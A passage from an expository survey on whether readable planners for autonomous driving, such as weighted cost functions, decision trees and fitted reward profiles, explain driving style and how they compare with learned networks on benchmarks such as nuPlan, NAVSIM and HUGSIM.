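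DrivoR learned each score from a program that calculates the correct value, so an engineer can check how often its predictions are right. This makes the scores' labels more meaningful than the name of an internal feature. But the weights don't show why the network rates one path safe and another unsafe. If the network misestimates an oncoming car's speed, a high safety weight won't correct the resulting safety score.

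The weights themselves can also be misleading, because a weight's effect depends not only on its size but also on how much the predicted score varies between paths. *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* (2026) lists the weights used to rank DrivoR's paths: 15 for progress, 14 for time to collision, 13 for staying on the road, 10 for avoiding collisions, 6 for driving in the right direction and 2 for comfort. The larger weight for progress does not necessarily mean that progress counts for more than avoiding collisions.

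*Driving on Memory* (2026) sets every weight except progress to zero in two versions of DrivoR, one with a memory component and one without cameras. This corrected for poor score predictions, which had often led the planner to choose paths on which the car never moved under the original weights. Reading the zero safety weight as a driving style would wrongly suggest a reckless driver. Using progress alone raised the driving score from 26.6 to 34.7 for the memory version and from 0.5 to 11.6 for the one without cameras.

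Engineers often choose such weights for performance. *Closing the Navigation Compliance Gap in End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a planner whose weights came from a grid search, which tries many combinations and keeps the best. Drivers' preferences affect that procedure only through the network's training data.

Learning a reward from human driving doesn't guarantee readable weights. *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies maximum-entropy IRL to 1,360 hours of expert driving. A search program proposes paths, and a deep network scores how human-like each one is. The network is a learned reward function, but it has no separate weight for closeness or delay to inspect.

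In the planner described in *Beyond Waypoint Regression*, a network assigns a cost to each path at each moment. An engineer can read that cost and override it with the formula

new cost = (1 − E) × learned cost + E × maximum cost

where E runs from 0 to 1 and comes from an outside source, such as a traffic-light signal. With E at 1, the path gets the maximum cost at that moment, whatever the network calculated. This makes the planner easier to correct, but it doesn't reveal why the network assigned the original cost.

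Rudin's condition that features be naturally meaningful already excludes most of these systems. A feature such as seconds of delay would meet it, but a network's estimate of safety probably would not. So the reply doesn't refute her argument, though it shows that counting the weights is a poor test of readability.

### Whether readable planners drive worse

The other reply is that readable planners may drive worse. The nuPlan benchmark allows a direct test because it gives all planners the true positions of other road users and a detailed map. It scores simulated drives from 0 to 100. The figures below come from *Mosaic* and *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026), which includes sixteen textbook planners in its comparison. *CaRL* (2025) describes one of the learned planners.

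| Planner | How it chooses its path | Score when other cars replay recordings | Score when other cars react |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Explicit score | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| Look's best textbook planner on this test | Explicit cost | 90.0 | 90.4 |
| Diffusion Planner | Network trained to imitate humans | 89.9 | 82.4 |
| FlowDrive | Network trained to imitate humans | 91.2 | 85.4 |
| CaRL | Network trained by trial and error | 91.3 | 90.6 |
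| GIGAFLOW | Network trained by self-play | – | 93.8 |
| FlowDrive with added rules | Network and rules | 94.8 | 93.0 |
| Mosaic | Explicit score, choosing between two planners | 95.6 | 94.2 |

PDM-Closed combines five target speeds with three positions in the lane, simulates the resulting 15 paths and scores them for traffic rules, progress and comfort. In reactive traffic it is 1.7 points behind the best network and at least 6.7 points ahead of the networks that imitate humans. However, its scoring method closely resembles the benchmark's. Look's planner uses a different cost function, although Look tuned that function's weights against the benchmark's score on training scenes.

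The best results come from combining both approaches. Mosaic takes one path from PDM-Closed and one from the version of FlowDrive with added rules, rejects any that would cause a collision, and scores the rest with weights of 7 for time to collision, 5 for progress and 2 for comfort. Each planner alone caused 25 collisions in 1,118 scenarios, while Mosaic caused 16. An engineer can see why Mosaic chose one path over the other, but not why FlowDrive's network proposed its path.

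Networks have a clearer lead on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores four-second plans. PDM-Closed, the readable planner, scores 89.1, compared with up to 94.6 for DrivoR and 94.8 for human drivers. *CLOVER* (2026) reports 94.5 for another camera-based network, and *TerraTransfer++* (2026) reports 95.5. Poor perception doesn't explain PDM-Closed's lower score, because the planner receives the true positions of other cars, while these networks work from camera images. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) finds that such access gives a moderate advantage on NAVSIM.

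Look's test on HUGSIM, a simulator that renders realistic camera images, compares planning more fairly because it kept the perception part of UniAD, a driving network from 2023, and replaced only the planner. Nine of the sixteen textbook planners scored higher than UniAD's planner and seven scored lower. The best one raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8. That planner first searches for a drivable path around stationary obstacles, then adjusts the car's controls to minimise an explicit cost function.

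UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs, and in 31 of them the best textbook planner completed the route using the same perception. The textbook planner improved on UniAD's by 17.8 points in scenes with oncoming cars, but not in scenes where another car steered at the planner's car, because UniAD's forecasts didn't include the turn. The improvement was largest, at 14.6 points, in scenes where the two planners drove at similar speeds, so slow driving alone doesn't explain it.

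UniAD is an old network to compare against, though. On the same 436 scenarios, the newer network WA-JEPA scored 44.9, above all sixteen textbook planners. DrivoR scored only 35.3 despite doing so well on NAVSIM, so a planner's rank depends heavily on the benchmark.

Scene difficulty also matters. When Qiu and colleagues compared hand-written and learned cost maps on NAVSIM, the learned map did better in hard scenes, where it gained 17.2 points over the original planner, but the hand-written map did better in medium and easy scenes.

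Small differences in such scores may also have little to do with good driving. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) built 42 pairs of NAVSIM paths that matched in the properties the benchmark scored. One path in each pair went an average of 8.8 metres against the direction of traffic, yet the original version of the score hardly changed. They found that only 0.14% of the plans they tested failed the comfort check, so the check can rarely be used to tell a gentle driver from a harsh one.

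Training on the score can widen this gap. After this training, one network's score rose from 86.3 to 90.5, while the average peak acceleration in its plans rose from 1.14 to 2.84 metres per second squared. The simulated controller smoothed out much of the increase, so the peak in the executed motion rose only from 0.88 to 1.20. Two planners with similar scores could therefore feel quite different to a passenger, especially in a car that followed its plans more closely.

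Making a planner readable seems to reduce its performance only slightly when it is given the position of everything around it, and more when networks can learn directly from images and from the benchmark's score. Engineers chose or tuned the weights of the successful readable planners to drive well on a test, so those weights don't describe human driving style.

### Whether people can use a readable policy

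A readable model is useful only if people can work with it. In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could work with driving policies written as decision trees. Each tree has a few yes-or-no checks, each comparing one quantity with a threshold. The results select a short formula that sets the acceleration and the lane change. Unlike a cost function, the tree turns a situation directly into an action, so a reader doesn't have to compare candidate paths.

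In a simulation of Interstate 94 in Michigan, a tree with four possible formulas and 49 parameters earned an average reward of 911, while three networks with 46 to 71,426 parameters earned 897 to 907. The tree made no unsafe lane changes in ten test drives. The largest network made three and once braked hard enough to count as a collision. However, another tree with four simpler formulas made 30 unsafe lane changes, so a readable policy was not necessarily safe. Each policy received 19 numbers: three for the car's own progress, speed and lane, and 16 for the distances and speeds of nearby cars. Rudin expects readable models to do well on this kind of data.

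Paleja and colleagues then asked 34 people to work out what a policy would do. Each participant saw a tree, a written version of the tree's rules, and a neural network. For each one, they calculated the acceleration and lane change in three situations, giving a score out of six. On the Interstate 94 policies, people were more accurate with the tree than with the network. They were also faster with both the tree and the written rules than with the network, and rated both easier to interpret. The tree and the written rules didn't differ significantly.

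The researchers also expected practice to help people more with the tree than with the network, but accuracy was highest on the first attempt, perhaps because participants grew tired or because the later situations involved more cars. They expected a picture of the traffic to make the policies easier to interpret, but it didn't.

These results are good evidence that people can follow a small readable policy, but the comparison favored the policy because calculating even a small network's output by hand is tedious. The participants didn't get a heat map or a written reason for the network's decision, so the study can't show that readable policies are easier to understand than after-the-fact explanations. The participants also predicted single actions and never judged whether a policy was aggressive.

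A similar experiment could test cost weights. One group would see the weights of two planners, and another would see explanations of the planners' decisions written after the fact. Both groups would predict which car takes the shorter gap in a new left turn. If the first group did no better than the second, the weights would have little practical advantage for judging style, even if they faithfully reflected how the planners make decisions.

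### Causal explanations from fitted weights

Howard, Hawes and Kunze (2025), in *Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles*, combine fitted weights with explanations of single events. They study recorded vehicles and ask whether one driver's action caused another's. Their method has four steps:

1. At the moment a driver acts, a program simulates other speeds and lanes that the driver could have chosen.
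2. It gives each simulated outcome a target score of e^(−d), where d measures how much the outcome differs from what really happened. An identical outcome scores 1, and very different ones score close to 0.
3. Linear regression finds the weights that best reproduce these scores from five measures: changing lanes, headway, high speed, low speed and avoiding strong outside forces such as collisions. Howard and colleagues call the resulting set of weights a reward profile.
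4. The program removes the other driver's action from the simulation and plans again with the same weights. If the best action changes by more than a set threshold, it reports a causal link.

The method can produce a sentence explaining that one driver slowed down because another overtook, and that the first driver prioritizes safety. In the left-turn scene, the explanation might be that the car turned because an oncoming driver had slowed down, and that the car would otherwise have waited. This is more informative than a heat map because it includes both a cause and a motive.

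Howard and colleagues tested the causal links on 115 scenes from recordings of German motorways. In each scene, they assumed that two vehicles close together in one lane influenced each other and that the other vehicles were independent. The method found 83.5% of the true links. Its F1 score, which combines the share of true links found with the share of reported links that are true, was 0.768. These figures imply that about 29% of the reported links were false.

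That was much better than their earlier method based on reward weights. But another version of the earlier method, which did not use them, had a higher F1 score than the new method. The test also checks only whether a link exists, not whether the stated motive is right. In one intersection scene, the program reported a link that was probably real, but the simulated car veered off the road both with and without the other driver's action.

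The reward profiles share several weaknesses with fitted weights. Howard and colleagues chose the five measures by hand, and acknowledge that when a driver's real motive is missing, other measures may stand in for it. They also chose how much each kind of difference adds to d, and the weights depend on those choices. The regression gives a low score to any alternative that differs from what the driver did, even one that would have suited the driver equally well.

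Two of the measures are also hard to separate. One rises with speed and the other falls, and between 25 and 35 metres per second their correlation is about −0.99. The program can therefore raise or lower both weights together with little effect on the fit. For a driver who prefers a middle speed, both weights would have to be negative, and someone who read them separately would conclude that the driver dislikes both fast and slow driving.

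Even the sign of the collision weight needs careful interpretation, because the formula for the collision measure contradicts the description beside it. The formula gives 1 when outside forces stay below a limit, but the description gives 1 when they exceed it. A positive weight therefore means avoiding collisions under the formula and seeking them under the description. The researchers' examples follow the formula.

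The main obstacle to reading driving style from these profiles is that each covers only a single instant. Howard and colleagues deliberately fit them this way so that a profile can capture a momentary lapse of judgement. A profile might help explain why a driver took a particular gap, but calling the driver aggressive would require consistent profiles from many decisions.

Another way to combine the two approaches is to teach a black-box model to write reasons based on a readable planner's decisions. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) does this with records from rule-based planners, keeping only drives without collisions or departures from the road. The researchers use the planner that performs best in each type of scene. PDM-Closed is strongest at most intersections, while a simpler car-following planner is useful for crawling and yielding. Because the model learns from several planners with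 different rules, even reasons that faithfully reflected its training might not describe a single driving style.
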